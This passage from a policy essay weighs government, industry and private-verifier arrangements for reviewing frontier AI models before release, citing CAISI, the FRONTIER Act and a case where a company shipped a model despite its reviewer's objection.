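Government inspectors don't depend on the company for business and can have real power over it, but it is less certain that they would have enough expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, has agreements to test some companies' models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model but wouldn't let it block any, and would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. CAISI's staffing would therefore limit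 how strong this check could be. The voluntary thirty-day review that Trump ordered in June doesn't let the government block a launch either, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains.

Inspectors who are independent of the companies may still depend on politicians. A new director of CAISI, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House declined in August to publish its framework for vetting models. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass. An official who can stop a release could also use that power to punish a company for other reasons. The Center for American Progress wants any government restriction on a model to come with public disclosure and a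 right to go to court.

Some industry leaders would prefer the industry to run its own reviews. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that American brokers must join and that can fine or expel them. Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise, but they also have reasons to delay a competitor or learn its secrets. An industry body would work better if membership were compulsory and a government agency could overrule it.

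Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change companies' behavior without other tools, such as measurement standards and a duty to fix deficiencies. That suggests dividing the work. A regulator could set the minimum criteria and assign private specialists to do the reviews, and a public official could have the power to stop a release, subject to the courts. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this arrangement, though it would let developers choose their verifier.

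Even that bill might not have stopped Heron's release. Larkspur's reviewer objected on 30 March, and customers got the model a week later. Under the bill, the company would still not have needed anyone's permission to launch, and a verifier who wrote reports every six months could easily have learned of the gap only in May. She could have alerted the Secretary in time only if she had already been following the release closely, someone had told her about the objection, and she had been willing to call the risk imminent within a few days.
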